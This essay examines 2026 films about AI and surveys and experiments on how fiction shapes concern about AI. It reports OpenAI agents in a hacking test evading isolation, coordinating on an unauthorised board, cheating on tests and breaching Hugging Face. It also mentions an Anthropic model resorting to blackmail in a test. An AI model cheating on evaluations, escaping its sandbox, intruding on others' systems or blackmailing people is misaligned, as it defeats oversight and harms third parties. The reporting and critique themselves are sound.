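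The film might have made a smaller difference that is harder to trace. A staff member who had seen it in the spring could have found Coxon's warning more believable, or known whom to call. Voters who watched it on Netflix in late September could have written to Congress. But the film reached Netflix a week after Coxon's post, so a graph of searches or letters from those weeks would mix its effect with that of the news. Even the forecast method used to study *13 Reasons Why* would not separate the two.

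It is easier to show that the alarm helped the film, by giving editors a reason to return to it. On 8 October, more than six months after the cinema release, Roher and Harris discussed the "new film" on an American news programme. Democracy Now!'s *The AI Doc* (2026) introduces the interview by saying that AI-driven hacks and other incidents since the release had further alarmed people who study the subject. Roher said he was "really scared" and struggling to keep what he had learned apart from the rest of his life.

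Not everyone in Congress was alarmed, either. House leaders gave no sign of planning broad AI legislation, and one senior Democrat said privately that Coxon was wrong. In Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026), Republicans dismiss the most extreme warnings as an attempt by AI companies to make money. The film had not convinced these politicians that the danger was real.

### RedState's suspicion

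The day after the Netflix release, the conservative site RedState suggested that the timing was not a coincidence. The headline of Becker (2026), *What Are the Odds?*, links the arrival of an "AI Doomer Doc" to a "kill switch" bill in the Senate, and the summary mentions other moves to regulate AI. The evidence given is that these things happened at the same time. That would be a reason to look for a connection, such as a message between the distributor and a senator's office, but it doesn't show that there was one.

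The film's ordinary release contract explains the date. Moore (2026), in *Sundance Documentary ‘The AI Doc’*, explains that the distributor, Focus Features, belongs to Universal, whose films usually go to Peacock for four months and then to Netflix for ten under a standing deal. *The AI Doc* was one of many Universal films to make that move this year. Moore had published the date at least three weeks before Coxon's post, so nobody chose it in response to the panic.

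The film's three years in production, which RedState presents in its headline as part of the mystery, make coordination less likely. In 2023 nobody could have known when OpenAI's models would break into another company's systems or when a researcher who had not yet joined Anthropic would leave it. Someone who knew this in August could have timed a bill to match the film, but the kill-switch idea was already before the House by then.

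Campaigners certainly organised around the film, and they advertised the campaign. They hoped that the Netflix release would increase pressure for regulation, and politicians who wanted regulation may have been glad of the publicity, but both could be true without a secret plan.

### Bender's objection and Ghost in the Machine

The computational linguist Emily Bender, who appears in *The AI Doc*, became one of its harshest critics. She agreed to an interview because she thought Roher was trying to make sense of the debate for his audience. After seeing the film at Sundance, she and Decca Muldowney called it a vehicle for "hype of the doomer-booster variety".

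The label puts people who fear AI and people who sell it in the same camp. Both groups expect superhuman machines, though they disagree about whether those machines would be wonderful or fatal. Bender thinks that expectation is the hype. A film that lets the two groups argue can look balanced while leaving their shared assumption unchallenged. She and Muldowney also complain that the film treats many different products as one thing called AI and confuses them with machines that don't exist. They say Roher let false claims pass, for example that AI can generate pictures "from scratch", when image generators depend on enormous collections of existing pictures. They also cite a Variety report that the film impressed the publicity teams of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind.

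Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher, criticizes the film on different grounds in Techdirt's *The AI Doc’s Falsehoods And False Balance* (2026). She objects that it gives Yudkowsky the same standing as a pioneering computer scientist such as Fei-Fei Li. She also objects that it places Harris between the two camps without saying that Tegmark's Future of Life Institute had given Harris's group $500,000, partly for work on messaging about extinction risk. Knowing this would have helped viewers judge Harris's advice.

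Some of her factual corrections are less clear-cut. In the film, Roher asks whether anybody taught Anthropic's model to blackmail, and Ladish says it learned to do that on its own. Weiss-Blatt replies that the researchers pressed the model hard and went through hundreds of prompts to get the result. Both could be right, since a carefully built test can draw out blackmail that nobody trained the model to commit. But viewers who hear only Ladish's answer will think the model resorted to blackmail much more readily than it did. On the sandwich line, she points out that laws on fraud, discrimination and privacy already apply to AI. That answers the literal claim well, although Congress had still passed no law specifically on building advanced models.

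Bender prefers *Ghost in the Machine* (2026), a 110-minute documentary by Valerie Veatch that premiered at Sundance a day before *The AI Doc*. Bender appears in both films, which grew out of their directors' experiments with image or video generators. Roher tells Altman in *The AI Doc* that playing with one impressed and frightened him. Veatch tried OpenAI's video generator, Sora, with a group of artists. Its racist and sexist output horrified her, as did the company's lack of interest in the problem.

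Veatch responded by reading about the history of the technology and interviewing about three dozen experts. *Ghost in the Machine* opens with Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that began posting Nazi messages soon after its launch in 2016. It then traces AI back through the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, where researchers set out the new field, to the founders of modern statistics and their support for eugenics. It also covers environmental damage and the poor treatment of the workers behind AI products. It focuses on present-day harms and their origins, whereas *The AI Doc* spends most of its time on what more powerful systems might do.

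Veatch deliberately left the company heads out of her film. In Bui's *Could AI Make This Documentary?*, Veatch says their views already fill the newspapers and that she wouldn't trust a story that featured them. Her choice avoids giving Altman a platform, but it also means nobody in her film asks him whether everything will be all right. Altman says in Roher's film that he can't promise this, and his answer is one of the more useful parts of it.

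No one behind *The AI Doc* seems to have replied to Bender directly. The closest to a reply is Tyrell's comment in the same article that they wanted to explain AI clearly to "the moms and dads of the world" who don't follow technology. He also says he believes in the technology but not in the companies, which would be an unlikely thing to say in an advertisement for them. Roher welcomes more films on the subject, including Veatch's. Some outsiders also defend the approach. Siskind and Gormely praise the film for leaving its experts' disagreement unresolved, and ScreenAnarchy's *THE AI DOC* (2026) recommends it as a double feature with *Ghost in the Machine*.

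The film's aim of reaching a general audience explains its simplicity, but not why Roher so rarely challenges his interviewees, which several favourable reviewers also complained about. But the events of the summer weakened Bender's argument that the film's fears concern imaginary machines. In January a viewer could still treat an AI acting against its makers' wishes outside the laboratory as speculation. By September OpenAI had admitted to such a case, though this is far from proof that AI will cause human extinction.

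The two documentaries may not have changed many minds. Bui, a self-described AI sceptic, thought other sceptics would probably leave both films with their opinions largely unchanged.

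## Two films made from AI news, AI Gone Wild and Artificial

On 12 October 2026, less than a month after adding *The AI Doc*, Netflix released *AI Gone Wild*, a 27-minute documentary about a cyberattack by OpenAI's agents. The attack took place in July and had been in the news since, so events clearly led to the film, not the reverse. The same is true of *Artificial*, Luca Guadagnino's comedy-drama about OpenAI, which screened at the New York Film Festival in October and is due in American cinemas on 25 December.

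### The breach of Hugging Face

An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to carry out a task with little supervision. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack and meant to keep them isolated from the internet and from one another. But METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI systems, found that roughly 1,200 of them were exchanging messages on an unauthorised board. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports that they used it to help one another cheat on the tests. This cheating led to the attack on Hugging Face, which about 700 agents joined.

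Hugging Face announced an intrusion in mid-July and suspected an AI agent, but learned only the following week whose agent it was. NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* reports that OpenAI then said two of its most capable models were responsible. OpenAI's staff did not direct the attack and did not know about it for several days, according to Perrigo (2026) in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*.

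| Date in 2026 | The breach | The films |
|---|---|---|
| June | | *AI: Probably Nothing to Worry About* shows at Tribeca; the press reports that Amazon has dropped *Artificial* |
| 7–13 July | The period that the outside investigators later study | |
| 21 July | OpenAI says its models were responsible | |
| 26 August | OpenAI and the investigators publish their reports | |
| 29 August | Dwarkesh Patel's essay starts a quarrel over how to describe the agents | |
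| October | | *Artificial* shows in New York |
| 12 October | | *AI Gone Wild* comes to Netflix |
| 21 October | | The press reports Hugging Face's complaint about the film |
| 25 December | | *Artificial* is due in American cinemas |

The breach got attention without a film. Within a week of OpenAI's admission, Perrigo described a "firestorm of industry debate". By then, dozens of companies led by the chipmaker Nvidia had formed an alliance to build open-source security tools, and many had signed a letter urging the American government not to ban AI models that anyone can download. The reports of late August renewed the coverage. OpenAI's was 37 pages long, and the one by METR and another research group, Redwood Research, was 91 (Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026)). That week more than 100 companies signed another letter, warning that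 the world had a "limited window" to prepare for worse attacks (Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026)).

### Giving the agents voices

*AI Gone Wild* is the fourth film in Instadocs, a Netflix series of quickly made documentaries about current stories. Its interviewees include Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face; Ryan Greenblatt, the investigator; Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now runs the AI Futures Project; and the journalists Kevin Roose and Nitasha Tiku. Netflix's list of interviewees includes no current OpenAI employees.

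The film also recreates the agents' conversations. *New Instadoc Depicts AI Agents' Unprecedented Hugging Face Cyberattack* (Pozirekides, 2026), an article on Netflix's own site, says these conversations are real. But it also says that the agents' behaviour "draws on" METR's report, which is a weaker claim than saying every line is a quotation. According to the article, the film-makers created the voices with AI. The agents had communicated in text, so there was no original sound to reproduce.

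Steve Yaccino, who ran the production, says the agents had different assignments, disagreed with one another and used various English colloquialisms. They also used emotional words and exclamation marks. Yaccino thought this looked like a deliberate choice by the AI and wanted the voices to convey it. His team typed fairly simple prompts into voice-generating tools and, after some trial and error, kept the results they liked best.

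The film came out 13 weeks after the end of the period that METR studied and 47 days after METR published the 91-page report on which the agents' scenes rely. Unless the film-makers saw a draft, they had only those 47 days to turn the report into scenes, generate the voices and finish the film.

### Whether the voices mislead

According to HWSW's Hungarian report *A Hugging Face CEO-ja utálja a Hugging Face incidensről szóló Netflix dokut*, Delangue was extremely disappointed that the film gave the agents human traits throughout and told the story in "full doomer mode". He had spent two hours in total suggesting corrections before the release and said the film-makers took up none of them. Haberler's Turkish report *Hugging Face CEO'su, Netflix'i yapay zeka belgeselinde felaket gibi göstermekle suçladı* (2026) adds that he accused them of leaving out some details, and that Netflix had not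 yet responded.

Like Emily Bender after *The AI Doc*, Delangue was complaining about a film in which he had agreed to appear. He also has a business interest in how frightening the story sounds, because Hugging Face distributes open models and a frightening film could strengthen the case for restricting them. Perrigo reports that many people saw the breach as a sign of what such models might do once they caught up with OpenAI's. But Delangue's complaint about the voices can be judged apart from his motives, and HWSW's reporter largely agreed with it, describing scary robot voices that present the programs as beings capable of human feeling and thought.

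People had been arguing about the same thing for six weeks. Patel, a podcaster, had published an account of the Hugging Face breach in which three AI "civilizations" rose and fell, with two important agents named Philip and Alexander. *Podcaster's Viral Post About the Hugging Face Hack Sparks Debate Over AI* (Wright, 2026) describes the reaction. The economist Christian Catalini replied that the model "did not want to escape" and that the real cause was a race between companies in which security slows everyone down. The neuroscientist Anil Seth thought Patel's language distracted from OpenAI's lax precautions and might persuade people that the agents were conscious and deserved rights. *How AI's humans talk about human-like AI* (Hurley, 2026) reports that Seth's post had 1.3 million views within days.

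Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objects even to saying that the agents went "rogue". In the AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, she argues that talk of machines with intentions excuses OpenAI while making its products look extremely powerful. She thinks basic engineering practices would have prevented the incident.

Patel answered that nobody could make sense of the agents' behaviour without words such as intention and collaboration. *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents* (Goedecke, 2026) argues that thinking of agents as roughly like people also helps to predict what they will do. Some agents worked for the group with no immediate benefit to themselves, some planned while others carried out the plans, and some refused to cooperate. Someone who expects agents to behave roughly like people would have expected all of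 this, whereas someone who thinks of them as ordinary programs needs a separate explanation for each behaviour. Goedecke adds that this implies nothing about an agent's inner life, just as people say that Amazon "wants" something without believing that a company has feelings.

That is a good defence of verbs such as "persuaded" and "cooperated", but a weak one of the film's voices. Viewers will understand a narrator who says that Amazon wanted to buy a rival. If an actor then read out Amazon's emails in a trembling voice, viewers would learn nothing more about what the company was likely to do next, and some might start to feel sorry for it. The film's emotional wording came from the agents' messages, which contained exclamation marks and expressions of awe, but the film-makers chose how it sounded. The transcripts do not show that the agents felt anything, and Wright, who occasionally uses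 human metaphors himself, warns against treating human-like language as a sign of conscious experience.

Giving each agent its own voice has a similar problem. Separate voices help viewers follow who is addressing whom, and the agents did have different tasks and disagree. But OpenAI attributed the attack to two models, so the hundreds of participants must largely have been copies of the same software. Viewers can easily forget this when each one sounds like a different person. Printing the messages on screen would have shown the cooperation while implying less about personality, although it would have been duller to watch. A caption saying that the voices were artificial might not help much if viewers ignore such labels, as Green and Brock's readers generally did.

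The worry about responsibility is easier to answer. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* argues that AI companies are responsible for what their models do, even though they do not fully control them. OpenAI left its models essentially unattended for days, and the models, which were trained to achieve objectives, went to great lengths to achieve them. A documentary could explain both points. Netflix's publicity raises the question of who is responsible when a swarm of agents causes harm, but the film's one-line description begins "Did AI just commit a felony?", which presents the software as the suspect.

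### Amazon drops Artificial

*Artificial* dramatises the crisis of November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman and he returned within days. Andrew Garfield plays Altman, Yura Borisov plays the scientist Ilya Sutskever, and Monica Barbaro plays Mira Murati, another OpenAI executive. The finished film also covers the company's origins, including Sutskever's time at Google under Geoffrey Hinton, played by Mark Rylance.

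Amazon MGM Studios developed and paid for the film, then dropped it when it was nearly complete. This happened shortly after Amazon deepened its business relationship with OpenAI, according to mxdwn Movies' *Luca Guadagnino's 'Artificial' Becomes a Hollywood Story Of Its Own* (2026). In The A.V. Club's *Artificial doesn’t pull punches in its scathingly comic look at OpenAI’s origins*, the reviewer finds it easy to see why such an unkind portrait of Altman might have upset people at one of OpenAI's partners. The independent distributor Neon later took the film on.

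That motive is plausible, but the evidence for it is circumstantial, and studios also drop films they expect to lose money. If the partnership was the reason, it matters beyond this film, because a company that is both a film studio and a large investor in computing, as Amazon is, can affect which stories about AI reach the public. Nobody studying how films affect attention would notice one that a studio had quietly shelved. *Artificial* was not shelved, and the dispute gave it publicity six months before its cinema release, although the coverage was more about Hollywood's conflicts of interest than the dangers of AI.

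### Ambition as the danger

Reviewers say *Artificial* blames people. The A.V. Club says the science comes second to the human drama and Garfield plays Altman as a manipulative Bond villain. The central character is Sutskever, a brilliant and painfully earnest man who dreams of computers that can think. At Google, he is restrained by Hinton, who first wants to know that such power is safe. Altman flatters Sutskever into joining a start-up with high ethical ideals, then pushes it to grow at the expense of those ideals. The reviewer thinks the film sides with sceptics such as Hinton against Altman, who has bet everything on speed over safety.

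Zacharek (2026), in *'Artificial' Is a Hugely Entertaining Movie About Despair for the Future*, found *Artificial* "despairing, but also exhilarating". So the film can leave a viewer gloomy about AI even though its villain is an executive rather than a machine.

This is close to Catalini's explanation of the breach, in which companies take risks because they are racing one another. The film also shows the kind of company that critics found missing from *Her*. Viewers of *Artificial* are unlikely to conclude that software alone causes the danger, but the film may encourage them to believe, mistakenly, that a nicer chief executive would remove it. The incentives Catalini described would remain if Altman left.

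*Artificial* may also be unreliable as a record of events, because a screenwriter dramatising private meetings must imagine at least some of what was said in them. Yaccino's team likewise had to imagine how the agents would sound, but *Artificial* gives its invented dialogue to living people, and viewers may take Garfield's performance as evidence of what Altman is like.

It is too early to say how the film will affect public opinion, and the effect is hard to guess from how it portrays Altman, its subject. The A.V. Club compares it with *The Social Network*, an unflattering film that Altman has credited with inspiring startup founders.

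### What a late film can do

Nick Holt's *AI: Probably Nothing to Worry About*, a more conventional documentary, screened at Tribeca in June, a month before the breach. It centres on Hinton and also covers Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, according to The Executive Brief's *Geoffrey Hinton warns AI is “dangerous” in Nick Holt’s Tribeca documentary*. Such a film can present what experts fear but, unlike an Instadoc, is unlikely to be ready while a particular incident is still news.

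Releasing films quickly does not make their effect on attention easier to find, however. Netflix says that Instadocs is meant to arrive "at the height of the conversation", so its films will coincide with attention peaks even if they have no influence. Comparing searches in the weeks before and after a release could also hide a real effect. Interest usually falls after a peak, so searches may decline even if the film has slowed the decline.

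The useful test of *AI Gone Wild* is whether it kept people searching for and reading about the breach for longer than they otherwise would have. A researcher could use the fall in searches after earlier security incidents to forecast the fall after this one, then check whether searches exceeded the forecast from 12 October. The forecast must allow for the late-August reports and Jacob Coxon's warning in September, both of which gave people new reasons to search. Viewing figures would help show whether the audience was large enough to matter, but, as with *The AI Doc*, Netflix's half-yearly report will not cover the film until 2027.

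There is a little evidence that the film prolonged coverage. On 21 October, three months after OpenAI's admission, Delangue's criticism of the documentary prompted news sites in Hungary and Turkey to run stories that mentioned the July breach. The two articles were short and mainly about whether Netflix had exaggerated, and they were a small addition to the coverage in July and August.

*Artificial* will be even harder to assess because it reaches cinemas three years after the boardroom crisis it portrays, at the end of a year in which OpenAI has made news for much more alarming reasons. The count should also begin in October, when the first reviews appeared, or even in June, when Amazon's decision put the film in the news.

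## Surveys and experiments on what fiction does to concern

To learn how a film affected its viewers, researchers have to survey them or, better, run experiments in which they decide who watches what. Comparing the film's release date with the dates of headlines and bills cannot show this. The few such studies have found little sign that films have made the general public afraid of AI. The most relevant experiment would show people a feature film about an AI escaping human control and then measure whether they took that risk more seriously, but nobody appears to have run it.

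### People who watch more science fiction

Riek, Adams and Robinson (2011), in *Exposure to Cinematic Depictions of Robots and Attitudes Towards Them*, asked 287 people which of 12 robot films they had seen and how they felt about robots. They recruited 132 of them at a London screening of *Blade Runner* and the rest online. People who had seen more of the films tended to have warmer attitudes towards robots. The number of films seen had a correlation of −0.28 with scores on a scale of negative attitudes, so it accounted for about 8% of the variance in those scores.

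When the films were considered individually, having seen *Bicentennial Man*, *Moon* or *WALL-E*, which all have likeable robots, was associated with slightly warmer attitudes. Having seen *The Terminator* or *2001: A Space Odyssey* made no measurable difference.

These results do not show that robot films make people like robots, because people who enjoy science fiction may be interested in technology to begin with, as Riek and colleagues point out. This difference can hide an effect in the other direction. Suppose that technology enthusiasts start with a fear of AI of 3 out of 10 and everyone else starts at 6. If only the enthusiasts see a frightening film, and it raises their fear to 4, a pollster would later find viewers at 4 and non-viewers at 6, as if the film had calmed people down. Researchers can adjust for traits such as age, education or politics, but only if they measured them.

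Brewer and colleagues interviewed 1,936 American adults in March 2020 and 1,205 of them again about six months later, which showed whose opinions had changed. They asked whether people supported developing AI, funding research on it or banning it. How often people watched science fiction did not predict their initial answers or how those answers changed.

Some combinations of habits did matter. Among people who regularly followed technology news, science fiction fans ended up more supportive of AI than people who did not watch the genre (2.89 against 2.30 on a scale from 0 to 4). Among the fans, those who often talked about technology ended up much less supportive than those who never did (1.77 against 2.65). Brewer and colleagues suggest that mostly favourable news makes menacing films look exaggerated, while menacing films give people more to talk about than friendly ones. They did not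 test either explanation, and the combinations together explained less than one additional percentage point of the differences in opinion. They also asked about support for AI in general, and a person can want more AI research while still fearing losing control of the result.

For *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (2022), Nader, Toprac and colleagues used focus groups and an online survey of Americans to study how much people watched and what they believed about AI on screen. People's beliefs about AI in entertainment were associated with their beliefs about real AI. This could mean that viewers learn from films or, equally, that they read their existing beliefs into what they see.

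In *A Survey of Beliefs and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Santos, Silva and colleagues, 2023), 113 of 121 respondents said that science fiction had influenced their view of AI at least slightly, and 16 of them said extremely. The sample was not representative of the public, since a third of respondents had doctorates and the researchers recruited through their own contacts and online forums, including ones about science fiction and AI. People are also poor judges of where their opinions come from.

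Frightening stories about a technology can coexist with enthusiasm for it. In February 2024, researchers asked 1,015 American adults about two technologies that so far exist only in fiction, uploading a human mind to a computer and making other planets habitable. People who watched more science fiction were more supportive of both, although *Black Mirror* has shown an uploaded mind suffering repeated electrocution. The researchers interviewed people only once, so they could not tell whether the viewing or the enthusiasm came first.

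### What the British public had heard

Surveys of viewing habits miss people who know the idea of a machine takeover but haven't seen the films. In *Scary Robots*, Cave, Coughlan and Dihal showed a representative sample of 1,078 British adults eight short statements about what AI might do. They ran the survey before ChatGPT existed. The table gives the results for four of the statements.

| What AI might do | Had heard this | Felt concerned | Thought it likely |
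|---|---|---|---|
| Make daily life easier | 53% | 13% | 48% |
| Make people over-reliant on machines and replace them in jobs and relationships | 55% | 51% | 35% |
| Let computers become more powerful than people | 44% | 45% | 30% |
| Satisfy people so well that they prefer AI to human company | 20% | 51% | 18% |

The idea closest to *The Terminator* was well known and worried nearly half of those asked, but slightly more people worried about dependence on machines. The statement about powerful computers was fairly mild, since it did not mention rebellion or harm. Cave and colleagues did not ask what people watched, so they could not trace any of these worries to films.

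People in Britain were pessimistic about AI in 2026 for more ordinary reasons. In a survey Euronews (2026) reported in May, four in ten said AI had more disadvantages than advantages. Bobby Duffy of King's College London, who co-authored the survey, said people were more fearful than excited and worried about jobs, particularly for the young.

### Experiments with robots on screen

Experiments avoid the problem of who chooses to watch a film, because researchers assign viewers at random. The best example using a whole feature film is *Meaning Through Fiction*, by Appel, Krause and colleagues. In it, 29 students watched *Robot & Frank* (2012), in which an ageing jewel thief befriends his robot carer, and another 27 watched *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2012), about a man who says he has built a time machine. The students answered questions straight after the film and again about two weeks later.

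Students who had seen the robot film said they had a much clearer idea of what a robot carer could do. The difference was a full point on a five-point scale, and it had hardly shrunk two weeks later. But they were not significantly more willing to use or buy such a robot. Appel and colleagues suspect that a clearer idea attracts some people and repels others. They also acknowledge that they may have had too few students to detect an overall change.

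Both sides in the debate about autonomous weapons claim that talk of "killer robots" frightens the public. Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts, tested this claim in an experiment they describe on the website Good Authority. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans what they thought of these weapons and which popular science fiction films and series they had seen. Half the sample got the questions about films first, which reminded them of fictional robots before they gave an opinion on real weapons.

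Neither this reminder nor the phrase "killer robots" made a significant difference overall. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and the reminder strengthened opposition only among the most dedicated fans. Young and Carpenter chose at random who got the reminder, so it probably caused that change. They could not randomly assign people to be fans, so watching science fiction may not be why fans were more opposed. Reminding people of films they saw years ago is also very different from showing them one.

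Few respondents mentioned science fiction when they explained their views in their own words. Most gave moral or military reasons for not letting machines decide to kill. This weakens the accusation that campaigners, or the films they allude to, scared the public into opposing autonomous weapons.

Pictures from films may matter more when the text beside them gives the same message. In an experiment that Brewer and colleagues describe, James Bingaman and others paired images with short texts that presented AI either as progress or as a Pandora's box. Some people saw menacing characters such as Skynet or Ultron, the villain of *Avengers: Age of Ultron*, and others saw helpful robots. Support for AI was lowest among people who got the menacing pictures with the Pandora's box text, and highest among those who got the helpful robots with the text about progress. Obozintsev compared similar texts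 in a University of Delaware thesis and found hardly any effect on opinions, though participants' comments often drew on killer robots from entertainment.

A story may also persuade better when it is about the person reading it. In experiments from October 2026, *The As-If Machine* tested personalised "what if" accounts of distant policy risks, written with the help of AI. Compared with an ordinary short scenario, these accounts moved opinions on protecting satellites from cyberattack by more than half a standard deviation (a measure of how widely people's answers differ). They moved opinions on science funding by only 0.16, possibly because people already had firmer views on it. If so, opinions on loss-of-control risk might also be easy to move, because few people have thought about it much. But films may not have the same effect, since they tell every viewer the same story about other people.

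### Disaster films about other risks

Researchers have studied two disaster films about other dangers in more detail. *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on the American Midwest, drew about 100 million viewers on 20 November 1983. That audience was large enough that even a small average change in opinion should have shown up in a national poll, while the audience for *The AI Doc* was too small for this. William Adams and colleagues at George Washington University polled Americans by telephone just before and after the broadcast and found almost no change in opinion. Most people already believed that nuclear war would be horrific, so they learned little from the film.

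President Reagan watched *The Day After* before it aired and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". In the same entry, he concluded that the country needed a deterrent and must make sure such a war never happened, which he had already believed.

In *The Day After Tomorrow* (2004), global warming brings on an ice age within days. Anthony Leiserowitz surveyed 529 American adults after its release, 139 of whom had seen it. He found that 83% of viewers were concerned about global warming, compared with 72% of non-viewers. About half the viewers said the film had made them more worried, and only 1% said it had made them less worried. As with *Don't Look Up*, people who were already worried may have been more likely to see the film, and people may misjudge how much a film has changed them. Only about a tenth of American adults saw it at the cinema, too few to move national opinion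 much. But Leiserowitz also found that it generated more than ten times as much news coverage as the United Nations climate panel's 2001 report.

Thomas Lowe and colleagues surveyed British cinema-goers before and after they watched *The Day After Tomorrow*. The film made viewers more concerned about climate change and keener to act, but also less likely to think that climate change would cause extreme events. They also had trouble telling the science from the drama. So a film can make people care more about a risk while making its worst consequences seem less believable, and a survey that measures only how worried people are would miss the second effect.

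### Whether films make the risk easier to dismiss

Some people who fear losing control of AI suspect that films have trivialised the danger. Kelsey Piper's complaint about *The Terminator* was of this kind. The argument runs as follows:

1. People who hear that AI could escape human control think of a film.
2. They know that a screenwriter made the film up.
3. They therefore treat the risk as made up too.

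How readily people think of films depends heavily on the question they are asked. For *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 students in Budapest, none of them studying science or technology. They held half the interviews before ChatGPT came out and half in 2024 and 2025. The table compares their result with those from the American and British surveys.

| What researchers asked | Country | Mentioned fiction unprompted |
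|---|---|---|
| To describe AI to a friend | Britain | 14 of 622 (2%) |
| The first thing that came to mind about AI | United States | 203 of 1,936 (about 11%) |
| To discuss AI at length, including the best and worst futures they could imagine | Hungary | 50 of 60 (83%) |

The surveys are probably a better guide to everyday thinking than the Hungarian interviews, because asking people to imagine the worst possible future encourages them to describe a film plot. Only about 1% of the Americans gave an answer that combined a catastrophe with a fictional example, though many wrote just a word or two. But a conversation about AI escaping control is closer to the interviews than to a question about AI in general, and many of the students thought first of *The Terminator*. Some knew its plot only from jokes and other people.

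Only six of the 60 students called science fiction entirely unrealistic, and two called it highly realistic. The most common view was that the films exaggerated a real problem.

The students mostly saw the danger as distant rather than unreal, typically placing the futures they had seen in films 100 to 200 years away. That could matter as much as disbelief, since someone who expects a problem in 2150 has no reason to ask for a law now. Jacob Coxon and other worried researchers, however, are talking about this decade. A few students reacted against the films' gloom and became more positive about AI. Vicsek and Pinter suggest that real concerns may lose credibility because they resemble film plots, but they did not measure this.

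Other evidence suggests that fiction makes a danger easier to dismiss. *Centering Public Perceptions on Translating AI Into Clinical Practice* quotes a member of a British focus group on AI in medicine who had first encountered the idea of AI in Arnold Schwarzenegger's films, which "represented to me that [it] is a fantasy world". This fits the trivialisation argument, but it is only one person's account. Appel and colleagues describe experiments by David Rapp and others in which readers used information from stories to answer questions about the real world. They relied on it less when the story had a fantastic setting than when it had a mundane one. The best evidence comes from British audiences for *The Day After Tomorrow*, though that film is about extreme weather rather than AI.

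Other results do not fit the idea that a link to films makes people discount the danger. Brewer and colleagues found no significant difference in support for AI between Americans who thought of a film and those who did not. In Bingaman's experiment, people who saw the Pandora's box text together with pictures of film villains were the least supportive of any group. A fiction label generally made no difference to Green and Brock's readers. *Socio-technical context for insertable devices*, on chips and other gadgets worn under the skin, argues that film associations can shape judgement even in people who would never say they believed a film.

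People may also discount fictional claims less as time passes. In 2007 Markus Appel and Tobias Richter reported that false claims in a fictional story influenced readers more after two weeks than immediately after reading, possibly because readers remembered the claims but forgot where they had read them.

Films probably lead some people to trivialise AI risk, more often by putting off concern than by dismissing it. This may also be getting rarer. Vicsek and Pinter found that the students they interviewed after ChatGPT's release relied less on films and more on their own experience of AI. Some found the films less far-fetched because a chatbot could already talk fluently.

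### Yudkowsky on fictional evidence

Eliezer Yudkowsky raised a more basic objection to the use of films in a 2007 essay, "The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence". He observed that discussions of AI often began with somebody mentioning *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*. He wrote that people who do this rarely take the film for a prophecy, but they go on to reason from it as if it were a historical case.

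A film cannot serve as a forecast, because a screenwriter picks events for their drama, not their likelihood. As Yudkowsky put it, "stories don't use probability distributions." A person who starts from the film and corrects for its exaggerations will probably still end up too close to it, since people tend to adjust too little from their starting point. The film also influences which possibilities people consider. If they start by discussing a war against robots, they may never get to an AI that has no interest in war. *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction* warns more mildly that writers aim to entertain and that the logic of their plots may leave out real social conditions.

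The argument applies equally to people who find the risk laughable. If *The Terminator* is no evidence that machines will turn on people, it is no evidence against it either. Someone who dismisses a warning because it sounds like a film is also basing their judgment on fiction.

Defenders of fiction can accept all of this and still argue that people can't weigh a possibility that has never occurred to them. A story introduces the possibility, and readers can then look for real evidence of how likely it is. *Robot & Frank* seems to have done something like this for the students who saw it, since they understood robot carers better without becoming keener on them. One of Santos and colleagues' respondents wrote that science fiction gives us a way to think about new uses and ethical problems.

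The Hungarian interviews support this defence but also show its limits. The students could describe a terrible future with AI in detail, but their good futures were mostly vague or close to the present, with better healthcare and robots that did the washing-up. Vicsek and Pinter blame this on a shortage of hopeful stories. Nearly all the terrible futures involved conscious machines and uprisings. Fiction had made that possibility very easy to think about, but had done much less to bring biased software or false information to mind. So stories can widen what people consider, but unevenly, and how vivid a danger seems is a bad measure of how likely it is.

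### Headlines about catastrophe

That unevenness underlies the complaint, familiar from the House of Lords inquiry, that talk of superintelligence distracts from present-day harms. Some of the experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* agreed, and traced the best-known accounts of AI to Hollywood and science fiction.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), political scientists from the University of Zurich, tested the complaint in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, all American except for 1,500 Britons in the second experiment. One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Other groups read about present-day harms or AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT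 to rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that they would differ in content but not tone.

In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, people who read about catastrophe became more likely to think that AI could cause one. The increase was 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point version of the same question, the effect was no longer statistically reliable after they corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested.

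The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about present-day harms. In the second experiment, readers of the catastrophe headlines rated the impact of these harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The larger third experiment found no such drop. In every group in that experiment, people thought AI was more capable of causing present-day harms than catastrophe, and more likely to do so, but they rated the potential impact of the two about equally.

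These experiments are large, and the researchers published their hypotheses in advance, so they are strong evidence against the idea that frightening headlines make readers less concerned about bias or job losses. But parliaments have limited time and foundations have limited money, so they may have to choose between dangers that a survey respondent can rate highly at the same time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, says the Zurich result leaves open whether talk of extinction distracts institutions from other dangers.

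The experiments also provide little evidence about films. Five headlines take a minute to read and have no characters to care about, so a two-hour film might have a larger effect. It might instead have a smaller one, since a headline looks like news and viewers can tell themselves that a film is only a story. The results also don't show whether the extra fear lasted until the next day.

### Where the results agree and what nobody has tested

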